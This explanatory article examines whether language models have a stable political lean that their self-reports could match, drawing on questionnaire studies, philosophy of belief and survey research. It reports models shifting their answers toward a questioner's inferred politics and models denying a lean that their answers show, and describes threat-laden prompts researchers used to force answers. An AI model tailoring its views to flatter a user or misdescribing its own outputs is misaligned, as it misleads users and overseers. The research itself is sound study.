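# Whether a language model has a stable political lean for its self-reports to match

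## How a model's political lean is measured and what the model says about itself

Since about the start of 2023, researchers have been giving political questionnaires written for people to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most models score left of centre. Yet when users ask an assistant about its own politics, it usually answers that it has none. According to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT replies to the direct question that it is a language model and has no particular views or political orientation.

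Questionnaire results can also change with the wording of the question. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave a late-2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the same 62 political statements under ten wordings of the question that introduces them. On an economic scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), the model scored −1.5 when asked how it "perceives" each statement and −3.2 when told to "state" its opinion. Nobody can call the model's denial false without knowing which of these scores, if either, is its lean.

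### Models, prompts and temperature

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) distinguishes base models, which have only learned to continue raw web documents, from conversational models, which developers train further to follow instructions. People mostly use conversational models, and most political tests examine them.

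A prompt is the text a model receives. It can include a system prompt, which is the standing instructions that the company or developer running a product puts ahead of the user's conversation. A prompt can also tell the model to adopt a persona, meaning a character or a political identity. A test in the default setting has no persona, no stated user identity and no political instruction.

A model's choice of each token can be partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives "agree" a probability of 60% and "disagree" 40%. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become about 69% and 31%, at temperature 2 they become about 55% and 45%, and at zero the model prints "agree" every time. (Each token has a score z, and its probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature.) Röttger and colleagues used a temperature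 of zero, while Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) used 1.0 in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*.

Setting the temperature to zero can make a model's answers look firmer than they are. A model split 51–49 in favor of "agree" will answer "agree" every time, and a trivial rewording that tips the split will make it answer "disagree" every time. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found this trade-off in open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. In the larger models, lowering the temperature left the total scatter in the scores roughly unchanged, but less of it came from chance and more from the wording of the prompt, most visibly in the Qwen models.

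### The Political Compass Test

The questionnaire researchers use most often is the Political Compass Test, a public web quiz that dates from 2001. Its makers thought a single left–right line was inadequate because people also used it to describe social attitudes. They treat left and right as essentially economic, so the test has a separate social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

The test has 62 statements. Fourteen are about the economy, and the rest cover personal values, wider society, the respondent's country and the world, sex, and religion. One statement is "The freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent chooses between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree". There is no neutral option, so someone who thinks both sides have a point must still pick one. Many models tend not to choose. Röttger and colleagues reviewed twelve earlier papers that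 used the test on language models and found that ten used prompts designed to make the model choose.

A weighted sum of the answers then gives two coordinates, each between −10 and +10. The test's makers don't publish the weights, so researchers have had to infer them. Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 random answer sheets to the website, recorded the coordinates, and fitted a formula that predicts new results with a typical error of about 0.003 points. In their reconstruction, 18 statements count towards the economic axis, 43 towards the social axis, and one towards neither. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different reconstruction, with 17 economic and 45 social statements. It divides the economic total by 8.0 and the social total by 19.5 to fit the scale, with fixed offsets of 0.38 and 2.41. The two reconstructions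 agree closely on how scores are calculated, though the weighting has flaws that matter for some results.

Törnberg and Schimmel score answers on a simpler scale than the official one, with +2 for strong agreement, +1 for agreement, −1 for disagreement and −2 for strong disagreement. They multiply that number by the item's direction, which is +1 if agreeing is the right-wing answer and −1 if agreeing is the left-wing answer. For example, one statement in the test is that if economic globalisation is inevitable, it should serve humanity before transnational corporations. Agreeing is the left-wing answer, so the direction is −1, and a model that picks "strongly agree" scores 2 × −1 = −2. The model's overall score is the mean over all the items. A model that always gave the milder of the two left-wing answers would score about −1.

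Some researchers, including Debevc and colleagues, use the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer instead of the answer it prints. If a model gives the globalisation statement 20% for "strongly agree", 50% for "agree", 20% for "disagree" and 10% for "strongly disagree", the expected answer on Törnberg and Schimmel's scale is 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.5, and the item scores −0.5. A single run at temperature zero would have printed "agree" and scored −1, without showing the 30% probability of disagreement.

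On the official scale, changing one economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average. The same change to a social answer moves the social score by an average of 0.47 points. The 1.7-point gap between GPT-3.5's two economic scores therefore equals about one and a half such changes to economic answers, or a larger number of smaller ones.

### From free text to a stance

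People rarely ask chat assistants multiple-choice questions, so some researchers use an open-ended format. The model writes freely, and a classifier, usually another language model, decides what position the text takes. Röttger and colleagues asked for texts such as a blog post giving an opinion on a Political Compass statement, and had GPT-4 label each one "agree", "disagree" or "neither". "Neither" included refusals and texts that argued both sides.

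To check GPT-4's labels, two of the researchers labelled 200 of the texts themselves, differing on only five. GPT-4 matched the final human labels for 99% of one model's texts and 100% of the other's. Labelling every text as disagreeing with the statement would have been right 79% of the time. The prompt had asked for a clear stance, which made the texts easier to classify than hedged ones would be.

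Debevc and colleagues had a model write an answer and then choose the option that fitted it. Where the written answer stated an explicit position and both steps gave a clear result, the two agreed in 95% of cases overall, but in only 75% for the smallest model. Rozado asked models for policy recommendations and had a small OpenAI model label the viewpoint in each as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. This measures the slant of text that a model writes without being given a statement to accept or reject, which is arguably closer to what worries people about political bias.

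### The usual result

Most assistants lean left when measured in their default setting. This finding has replicated across many models, several questionnaires and some methods that don't use a questionnaire.

In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel tested six models from five developers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All six came out left on the Political Compass Test, with means between −1.23 and −0.42 on the ±2 scale, and on a typology quiz from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. On 57–63% of 1,540 further Pew survey questions, each model's answers were closer to those of Democratic respondents than to those of Republican respondents.

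*The Hidden Bias* (2025) likewise placed every model it tested in the economically left, socially libertarian quarter of the compass. Rozado measured conversational models with four methods and found a left lean. One method compared the models' vocabulary with that of speeches in the US Congress. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play scenarios and found that seven of eight models leaned left. The eighth, Grok, averaged slightly right of centre, but its scores varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant.

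These numbers show only a partial lean. A model that sides with Democrats on 60% of questions sides with Republicans on many others. Debevc and colleagues counted how many individual answers pointed in the left or libertarian direction. A model that ignored the content would score 50%, and the largest Gemma model scored about 70% on both axes. The direction can also depend on the topic. Gurgurov and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models were left-wing on climate and right-wing on law and order.

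Random answers average out to roughly the middle of the compass, so a score near the centre may not show moderation. The smallest Gemma model scored there, with exactly the 50% that chance predicts. This is weak evidence that the model is moderate, and it is more likely that its answers hardly depended on the statements.

### What models say about themselves

A self-report is a model's response to a direct question about its political lean. Self-reports can take several forms, which don't all make the same claim.

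The familiar self-report is a denial of having any opinion. Röttger and colleagues showed ten models the four answer options without requiring a choice, then sampled 100 of the replies that didn't pick one. Of these, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion. The sample included only non-answers, so it doesn't show how often models deny having opinions in general. In the same sample, 63 replies argued both sides of the statement and 22 argued only one, so at least 17 replies disclaimed any opinion and still argued for one side.

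A claim of neutrality goes further than a denial of having opinions, since a system without opinions could still produce slanted text. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the opening words of a sentence about abortion access in America. The model called the topic complex and sensitive, promised a neutral summary and began listing arguments. That promise was about one answer, whereas a full self-report of neutrality would cover the model's political answers as a whole.

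A model could also name a lean ("my answers tend to come out left of centre") or give a conditional answer ("if you make me choose I tend to pick left-wing options, but in an essay I usually set out both sides"). Models already give something like the conditional answer when the prompt imposes the slant. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) sorted model outputs by how they handled neutrality. On political opinion questions, 98% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers were classed as presenting a reasonable range of views. When a prefix imposing a viewpoint was added, 93% were classed as being transparent about the output. However, it is much easier for a model to be open about a slant that the prompt states than to report one that nobody mentioned.

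Debevc and colleagues found that telling models to answer as a centrist gave results close to the default ones, which they took as indirect evidence that the models in effect treat their default stance as centrist. But the instruction may mostly make models answer less strongly. In the largest Gemma model, it cut the share of "strongly" answers on economic items from 61% to 21%, while the share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%.

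### What an accurate self-report would have to match

A self-report is accurate if it matches what it describes, but it isn't obvious what a model's political self-report describes. The statement "I have no political opinions" could mean that the model has no inner convictions or that its answers show no political tilt. No questionnaire can refute the first claim, because a questionnaire only records answers. Researchers can test the second, and it is false for most assistants in the default setting.

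If a model instead names a lean, whether it is right depends on how specific the claim is. GPT-3.5's two scores, −1.5 and −3.2, are both left of centre, so "my answers lean left" would be true under both wordings, but a claim about how far left would not. A change of side is a more serious problem for a self-report. When Törnberg and Schimmel had the questioner introduce themselves as a conservative Republican, five of their six models moved to the right half of the Political Compass Test. For those models, "my answers lean left" is true in one setting and false in another, so the claim needs to specify the setting.

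The question is whether a language model has a political lean stable enough to make its self-report right or wrong, and at what level of detail. If it does, a model that denies its answers tilt is mistaken. If the lean changes with the setting, some of the mismatch between the self-report and the measured lean comes from asking for a single position when the model has several, and a correct report would have to say how the answers vary. Researchers hold three views of what a model's lean is, and an accurate self-report would have to match something different under each.

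## Three views of what a model's political lean is

On the measurement-error view, GPT-3.5's two economic scores are imperfect readings of one underlying position, so one can average them to estimate its lean. On the artefact view, each score reflects only the wording that produced it, and there is no more general lean behind either. On the dispositional view, a model's lean is a stable pattern in how its answers vary with context, so the difference between the scores is a fact about the model, and any one score describes only part of the pattern. Papers on language models more often assume one of these views than argue for it.

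Some notation makes the disagreement easier to see. Write the political score of a single answer as

y = m + a + b + c + e

Here m is the model's general lean, and a is its departure from that lean on the issue being asked about. The setting (wording, answer format, language, system prompt and who seems to be asking) causes a shift b on every issue and an extra shift c on this one. Finally, e is random variation from token sampling.

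All three views treat e as noise. On the measurement-error view, b and c are also noise and should cancel out over enough settings. On the artefact view, m is only an average over the questions and settings a researcher happened to pick. On the dispositional view, b and c are repeatable, and a description of the lean has to include them.

### One lean, measured with error

The case for a single lean starts from the standard way to handle noisy measurements, which is to average them. If the errors are independent and centre on zero, averaging n readings divides the error variance by n. For example, if rewording a questionnaire moves a model's score with a standard deviation of one point, the average over ten wordings will typically be off by about 0.3 points, and the average over a hundred by 0.1.

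On this view, averaging over more wordings also improves reliability, the share of variation in a measurement that would reappear if the measurement were repeated. If V is the variance of true leans across a set of models and E is the error variance for one wording, reliability is V/(V + E) for one wording and V/(V + E/n) for the average of n. When V and E are equal, reliability is 0.5 for one wording and 0.91 for the average of ten.

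However, averaging can't remove an error that every measurement shares. If forced choice itself pushes models to the left, the average of a thousand forced-choice questionnaires will be too far left as well. So this view is supported only if different kinds of measurement agree. Rozado looked for such agreement in 20 conversational models.

The first of Rozado's four methods compared the models' wording with 2,000 two-word phrases, half typical of Democrats in the US Congress and half typical of Republicans. Every conversational model's phrasing was closer to the Democrats'. To check this method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the results correlated at 0.80 with AllSides' ratings of the outlets' bias. The second method examined the models' policy recommendations, most of which leaned left. For the third, another language model labelled the tone of the models'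 comments about 290 public figures, and the comments tended to be warmer about figures on the left. For the fourth, Rozado gave each model three political questionnaires ten times each, asking every question in a fresh conversation, and the average scores were again left of centre.

A model's vocabulary and its questionnaire answers lean the same way, which would be odd if each lean were only a product of its test. But the four results are not fully independent. The vocabulary method used the same recommendations and comments as the two labelling methods, and one OpenAI model did all the labelling. Rozado also suggests that phrases typical of Democrats, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English.

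Agreement on direction is also not enough to support this view. If all four methods measure one lean with error, they should roughly agree on which models lean furthest. Rozado put the four results on a common scale and averaged them into a single ranking, but this can be done whether or not the methods agree on the order. Rozado says it is uncertain what ranking a different mix of methods would give.

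Rozado also tested six base models, which scored near the centre on the questionnaires but showed a mild left lean on the other three methods. Rozado suspects this is because base models often answer questionnaires incoherently. That is plausible, but averaging doesn't fix this kind of error. If a model with lean m answers at random a fraction r of the time, its expected score is (1 − r)m, and repeating the test only gives a more precise estimate of that smaller number.

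### How consistent models were in 2024

A general lean also requires answers that are consistent across questions. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) provides the most systematic evidence from 2024 that models' answers are. The researchers tested models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, counting translations, and two of them checked the topics and questions in English. A consistent model would give similar answers to paraphrases of a question, related questions on the same topic, translations, and multiple-choice and free-text versions.

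To measure similarity, they compared the probabilities a model gave to each answer. For two sets of probabilities P and Q with midpoint M = (P + Q)/2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log(p/M) + ½ Σ q log(q/M)

where the sums run over the possible answers. It is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they separate. With more than two variants of a question, Moore and colleagues found the central distribution closest to all of them and averaged the distances from it. They give about 0.46 as the highest possible inconsistency with two answer options, a figure that matches the square root of the divergence in natural logarithms. On that scale, a model that supports a policy with 90% probability under one wording and 70% under another scores about 0.09. A move from 76% to 24% scores about 0.19.

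Moore and colleagues also put the controversial US questions to 165 people, 84 of whom answered related questions on one topic and 81 answered paraphrases. Large models were about as consistent as people, or more so, across both related questions and paraphrases. Across related questions, average inconsistency was 0.29 for people, 0.19 for the larger Llama 3 chat model and 0.12 for its base version. Some inconsistency between related questions is reasonable, since a person can think euthanasia is immoral and still want it to be legal.

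The comparison favors the models, though, because a person's single answer to each question counts as 100% for that option, while a model's score uses its probabilities. A person who is almost undecided and switches from "yes" to "no" scores the maximum, 0.46. A model that moves from 55% "yes" to 45% "yes" has also changed its preferred answer, but it scores about 0.04. An undecided model can therefore be scored as consistent, which may be part of why base models came out as more consistent than chat models.

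The results also give little evidence about whether a model has one general lean. A model that is firmly left-wing on climate and firmly right-wing on policing would be perfectly consistent within each topic. Moore and colleagues found that paraphrase causes only small shifts (b and c), but their measure doesn't capture how far the lean differs between issues (a). Consistency also varied by topic. Llama 3 scored zero on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, not far below the maximum. Moore and colleagues concluded that models are consistent more often than not, and that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for having a value.

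### Nothing behind the answers

According to the artefact view, a model at temperature zero can give the same answer to the same prompt every time and still have no lean in any useful sense, if that answer gives no information about how it would respond to a different prompt. "The model leans left" would then describe only the model's output on one questionnaire. Of the researchers discussed so far, Röttger and colleagues come closest to this position, because they found that answers changed with the wording and between forced choice and free text.

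One result from Moore and colleagues supports this view. They added the names of values, such as "universalism", to items from a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure those values. If the models were responding to the meaning of the prompt, the relevant name should have affected their answers more than an unrelated one, but it affected them less. So the prompt changed the answers, but not in a way that tracked the values it named.

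Another argument draws on how language models work. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chat assistant as playing a character. The text at the start of a conversation describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues it with what such a character would plausibly say. Later text can extend or overwrite the character. Shanahan and his colleagues deny that a base model has a "true authentic voice", so on their account there is no point in looking for its real politics behind the roles.

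Their analogy is the game of twenty questions. When a user asks a model to think of an object, the model gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without first choosing an object and keeping it in mind. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. They note that a model could avoid this by writing its choice down in hidden text. Many characters could fit the text of a conversation at any point, just as many objects could fit the answers in the game.

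If a model answers the 62 statements of a political test in one conversation, its early answers become part of the text that later answers have to fit. A few left-wing answers at the start could lead to more, so some of the consistency in the results would come from asking the questions together. Asking each question in a fresh conversation, as Rozado did, removes this effect.

On the role-play account, a model has no hidden opinion, but it can still have a fixed tendency to produce some characters more often than others in a given context. If 80% of the replies a model would give to a neutral question lean left, that percentage is a stable fact about the model, even if no particular reply expresses what it "really" thinks. Shanahan and colleagues were also describing base models, and further training can narrow the range of characters. Rozado found a stronger lean in conversational models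 than in base models, which is compatible with an assistant character that has a lean of its own.

Training may even change whether a model can be said to have beliefs. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are defective only if they predict badly, so they aren't beliefs, even if some represent the world. Training that rewards truthful answers could make those states defective when they are false, and so turn them into beliefs. The argument works better for facts than for politics. Human raters can reward a model for naming the right capital of France, but it is much less clear what it would mean to reward a truthful answer about whether abortion should be legal.

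### A pattern of dispositions

If a model has stable tendencies but no hidden opinion, its lean might consist in those tendencies. Schwitzgebel (2002) develops such an account for people in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*. A disposition is a tendency of the form "if condition C holds, the thing will probably enter state S", such as salt's tendency to dissolve in water. A dispositional stereotype is the cluster of dispositions that people associate with a trait or a belief. The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge includes saying so when asked, looking there when one wants a beer, and being surprised to find none. On this account, having the belief is just matching the stereotype well enough in the respects that matter in the context.

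No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for holding a belief, including the disposition to assert it. A model's self-report is therefore one piece of evidence among many. A model that picks left-wing options and writes left-wing policy advice matches much of the stereotype of a left-leaning respondent. If it also says it has no political lean, it departs from the stereotype in one respect.

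People can match a stereotype in part too. Schwitzgebel's example is Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to a friend over lunch, sees through her son's denials when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods would admit it to her therapist. Schwitzgebel thinks she is in between believing and not believing that he smokes, and that once someone has described what she would say, feel and do in each situation, there is no further fact about what she believes. This differs from believing it with, say, 60% confidence, because she is confident in each situation, sometimes that he smokes and sometimes that he doesn't.

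In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel considers the related case of people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but tend to act as though they assumed otherwise. Neither their words nor their behaviour settles what they believe. A model that denies having a lean while its answers tilt left is similar, although it's doubtful whether a denial that developers may have trained it to give can be called sincere.

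The account also needs a way to decide which departures matter. A person who believes there is beer in the fridge will normally say so, but staying silent because speaking would set off a bomb doesn't count against the belief. Schwitzgebel calls such a departure excused. He offers no general rule for excuses, but one consideration is whether the departure happens only in a narrow range of circumstances. A system prompt that tells a model to argue the conservative case looks like a good excuse for conservative answers. A user's mention of being a conservative, which was enough to move most of Törnberg and Schimmel's models to the right, is a harder case, because nobody told the models to change their answers and many real users reveal their politics.

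Schwitzgebel treats conscious experience, such as feeling surprise at an empty fridge, as central to belief, and nobody knows whether language models have any. Only the part of his account about behaviour clearly applies to them, but that part is enough to describe how a model's answers lean.

Some philosophers also object to the account as applied to people. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (a different Moore from the one who studied consistency), describes Schwitzgebel's contrast between "superficial" accounts, which identify a belief with a surface pattern, and "deep" accounts, which identify it with whatever causes the pattern. On a deep account, two models that gave identical answers in every setting could still differ politically if their answers had different internal causes. That difference would matter to a researcher trying to change a model's lean,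 but it wouldn't affect the accuracy of a self-report that only described the model's answers.

The greater danger for the dispositional view is that a model can satisfy it too easily, because any set of answers forms some pattern. Schwitzgebel accepts that stereotypes are useful because people who match part of one usually match the rest, and that they would have little point if everyone were like Geraldine. The corresponding requirement for a model is that some of its answers help to predict others. Without that, the dispositional view is indistinguishable from the artefact view.

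### The same dispute about people

Political scientists have argued over similar positions since the 1960s, because people's survey answers are unstable too. Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) describes a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

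Converse proposed that some people have perfectly stable opinions and the rest have no opinion and answer as if flipping a coin. If a share s of people have stable opinions, the share who take the same side twice is s + (1 − s)/2. Setting this equal to 13/20 gives s = 0.3, so about 70% would be guessing. The model also predicts that a person's first answer will forecast the third as well as the second answer does, since people who answer at random don't gradually drift. Converse generally found this pattern, with an almost perfect fit for a question about government and private enterprise in areas like housing and electricity, and a somewhat worse fit for the others. He concluded that many people have no meaningful beliefs even on issues that political elites have fought over for years.

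Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed the questions instead. Vague questions and answer categories add error to an attitude that may itself be stable. After estimating this error and applying it to Converse's results, Achen attributed nearly all of the inconsistency to it. The forecasting pattern fits both explanations, because if each person has a fixed attitude and every interview adds independent error, answers from any two interviews will correlate equally well, however far apart the interviews are.

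*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) proposes that most people hold conflicting considerations on an issue, meaning reasons to favour one side or the other, rather than one fixed attitude. They answer a survey question by averaging whichever considerations come to mind, which are more likely to be ones they have thought about recently. In one interview, a teacher wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

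This can make a person's answers unstable even when their mix of considerations stays the same. Suppose a person has six considerations in favour of a policy and four against. If only one comes to mind in each interview, the person supports the policy 60% of the time and gives the same answer in 52% of pairs of interviews. If five come to mind and the majority decides, the person supports it 74% of the time and gives the same answer in 61% of pairs.

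The theory also explains why the order of questions matters. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. On this theory, most opinions have "both a central tendency and a variance". Contrary to one of the theory's predictions, making people stop and think about an issue before answering didn't make their answers more stable over time.

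The dispute continues. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer. Better-written questions didn't significantly reduce this, and neither did asking the same lead-in question both times to bring the same considerations to mind. Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in people.

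### Where the comparison with people fails

Achen's position corresponds to the measurement-error view of models. Converse's account of people without opinions corresponds to the artefact view, but only partly, because he also thought that some people have completely stable opinions. Zaller and Feldman's theory is closest to the dispositional view. In their theory, a person has a fairly stable set of considerations, and context affects which of them the person draws on, much as a prompt makes some of a model's possible answers more likely than others.

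Converse's explanation fits language models poorly, however. He thought people gave meaningless answers because they knew or cared little about the issue. Large models have been trained on vast amounts of text about most political issues, including euthanasia, on which Llama 3 was so inconsistent. Their answers are therefore unlikely to be unstable because of ignorance.

Converse's figures also describe a population. Thirteen people in 20 can stay on the same side of an issue because some have stable views and others guess. One model is more like one respondent, so it would instead give firm answers on some issues and near-guesses on others. Reliability also depends on the sample. The same questionnaire could have high reliability among models that differ widely and low reliability among six assistants that all lean left to a similar degree.

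In other ways, models are much easier to study than people. Survey researchers must worry that people will remember the question or change their minds between interviews. With an unchanged model, a researcher can ask the same question in a thousand fresh conversations and observe the spread of answers directly. The randomness that Jenke and King find in people has a counterpart in the random sampling of tokens, which a researcher with the right access can turn off by setting the temperature to zero. If the model's answers still change when the question is reworded, sampling can't be the reason.

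Models are also more changeable than people in one important respect. A survey question can bring some considerations to a person's mind, but it can't normally make a socialist answer 62 statements as a conservative would, whereas a single line in a system prompt can change a model's answers nearly that much. The range of settings is therefore much wider for models, so an average over all of them means less.

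### Three ways to lack a single lean

"The model has no single lean" can mean at least three things. The table shows three imaginary models. Each entry is an average over many statements, on a scale from −1 (fully left-wing) to +1 (fully right-wing). For half of the statements, agreeing is the left-wing answer.

| Imaginary model | Economy, default setting | Crime, default setting | Economy, conservative questioner | Crime, conservative questioner | Overall |
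|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers have no political content | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lean differs by issue | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Lean differs by setting | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

All three models have an overall score of zero, and calling any of them a moderate would be misleading.

A model's answers have no political content if they don't depend on the statement's meaning. The model might answer at random, always choose the first option, or agree with everything. Reversing a statement exposes this, because a model that agrees both that taxes should rise and that they should fall is not expressing a view about taxes. On a questionnaire where agreeing is more often the left-wing answer, a model that agreed with everything would appear left-wing because of the questionnaire's wording. Converse thought that people without an opinion on an issue should be left off the scale, and the same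 applies to a model like this.

The model whose lean differs by issue does have political positions, and they may be very stable, but no single position sums them up. Its overall score depends on how many statements in the questionnaire are about the economy and how many are about crime, so it could score left of centre on one fair test and right of centre on another. Many people are like this, and a description such as "left-wing on the economy, right-wing on crime" fits them well. The measurement-error view still applies to such a model, as long as researchers measure its lean on each issue separately.

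A lean that differs by setting is a more serious problem for the measurement-error view. The third model's answers are fully left-wing in one setting and fully right-wing in the other, so the average describes neither. A test run only in the default setting would show a strong, highly repeatable left lean, and more repetitions would make that result seem more certain.

Real models probably combine all three. A model might give near-random answers on obscure issues, lean in different directions on prominent ones, and also tend to shift towards the questioner's views. Researchers can tell these apart only if they vary both the issue and the setting in the same experiment.

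### What would decide between the views

Testing which of the three views is right requires comparing different kinds of wording, such as wordings that ask what the model "perceives" and wordings that tell it to "state" its opinion. The measurement-error view predicts nearly the same average from both kinds. The dispositional view allows a gap but predicts that it will reappear with new statements. On the artefact view, the gap found with one set of statements doesn't predict the gap with the next. Repeating a test with more wordings of the same kind won't help, because two large random samples from one pool of wordings will have similar averages whichever view is right.

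The three views also disagree about whether different tests should rank models in the same order. If each model has one lean, the models furthest left on a forced-choice questionnaire should also write the most left-leaning essays and make the most left-leaning decisions. The artefact view predicts little or no relation between the rankings. On the dispositional view, the rankings can differ, but each should be repeatable. A model that is left-wing on questionnaires and balanced in essays should show the same pattern if someone runs both tests again.

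The views also differ over how a model's score should change with the language, the system prompt or the apparent questioner. On the measurement-error view, the shifts should be small compared with the differences between models and have no consistent direction. Large shifts are evidence against this view. They favour the dispositional view if they follow the political meaning of the change, so that a conservative questioner gets more conservative answers, and if researchers can use the shifts in some settings to predict those in others. They favour the artefact view if a politically irrelevant change, such as reordering the answer options, moves the score just as much and nobody can predict the direction.

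Part of the disagreement would remain even with complete data, because it concerns which settings should count. A defender of a single lean can argue that the default setting shows the model's own position and that a conservative questioner distorts it, just as a threat can make people say things they don't believe. On the artefact view, the default setting is just another prompt, and the answers it produces are no more the model's own than any others. On the dispositional view, which settings count depends on why someone is asking. A company that runs an assistant under one fixed system prompt needs to know the lean under that prompt, while a regulator concerned about the public needs to know how the answers vary across users.

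## Whether the lean survives a change from forced choice to free text and concrete decisions

A model with one political lean should show it whether it picks from four options, writes a blog post or votes on a bill. The first thorough check, on models that are now old, suggested that the lean often changes with the format. In January 2024 Röttger and colleagues gave the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test to ten models: two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two versions of a small model from the French company Mistral, and Zephyr, a variant of Mistral's model.

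### Pushing models to choose

The researchers began by showing each model the four answer options without telling it to pick one. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and the newer GPT-3.5 picked one only once. The smallest Llama 2 model picked one for 6.5% of the statements and the middle-sized one for 45.2%. Even the two Mistral models, which answered most often, gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the statements. Nearly all the non-answers the researchers sampled included a denial of having opinions.

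They then tried four increasingly forceful instructions. The first told the model to answer only with the label of an option. The second added that it had to pick one of the four options, the third that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the fourth that the user's grandmother would also die. GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers under any of them, while the GPT-3.5 models gave valid answers to at least 80.6% of the statements. Llama 2 followed the first two instructions but not the two with threats. The older Mistral model followed all four.

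A forced-choice comparison of these models would therefore have left out GPT-4 and put the others under different amounts of pressure. Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes sides only when forced, the side it takes is poor evidence about the model. That seems too strong, because a voter who dislikes every party but always votes for the same one still reveals a preference. Whether forced answers are informative depends on how consistent they are, which the researchers tested next.

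They asked the two most compliant models, the older Mistral and the newer GPT-3.5, for an opinion in ten slightly different ways. Between two of these wordings, GPT-3.5's economic score moved 1.7 points and its social score moved from −1.9 to −4.4. Mistral's economic score moved from −3.6 to −6.0 and its social score from −5.2 to −3.5 when the question asked how it "perceives" the statements instead of asking for its "perspective". Across both axes combined, each model moved about three points, which is more than the distance the test's makers put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

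Changing the wording also flipped individual answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". It gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14. The wording changed how far left the two models scored, but both stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass throughout.

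### From listed options to free text

In the last experiment, Röttger and colleagues dropped the answer options and asked the same two models for opinion writing on each statement, such as a blog post or podcast contribution, again in ten versions. They still told the models to take a clear stance, so this was only partly like ordinary use. With the change in format, GPT-3.5's majority position reversed on 19 of the 62 statements and Mistral's on 23, always from agreeing to disagreeing.

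The researchers describe the new answers as generally more right-wing on the economy and more libertarian on social questions. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of statements:

| Model | Economic, moved right | Economic, moved left | Social, moved libertarian | Social, moved authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Mistral | 7 | 3 | 9 | 4 |

The economic shift is a net two statements for GPT-3.5 and four for Mistral. If each reversal were equally likely to go either way, GPT-3.5's split or a more right-wing one would occur about a third of the time, so this is very weak evidence that free text makes models more right-wing.

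The one-way pattern also counts against an ideological explanation. A model that had really become more right-wing would stop agreeing with some left-wing statements, but it would also start agreeing with some right-wing statements it used to reject. Neither model did that even once. A habit of agreeing with whatever statement appears above a list of options would produce this pattern. Survey researchers call the habit acquiescence, and *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites it as a reason to test models in open text as well as multiple choice. If the habit disappears in free text, the direction in which the model's score moves depends on the test's wording. The score moves right on statements where agreeing is the left-wing answer, and towards libertarian on statements where agreeing is the authoritarian one.

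The models could also have a habit of disagreeing in free text. About four-fifths of the texts that the researchers labelled by hand disagreed with the statement, and a model asked for a punchy opinion piece may tend to argue against the claim. Both formats presented each statement in the same direction, so the experiment can't distinguish a habit of agreeing in one format from a habit of disagreeing in the other.

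The models' free-text answers were also somewhat inconsistent with each other. GPT-3.5 agreed with 13 of the 62 statements in one writing task and disagreed with them in another, and Mistral did the same with 10. On other statements, the models kept the same position however the researchers asked. Röttger and colleagues suggest that a model can have something like a settled character on some issues and draw from a range of characters on others, and that more thorough training might make future models more stable.

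They recommend making local claims instead of global ones. The experiments support the local claim that GPT-3.5 picks mostly left-wing options on this test when told to choose. The global claim that GPT-3.5 is left-wing would need evidence from the uses that people care about.

### Separating a lean from a habit of agreeing

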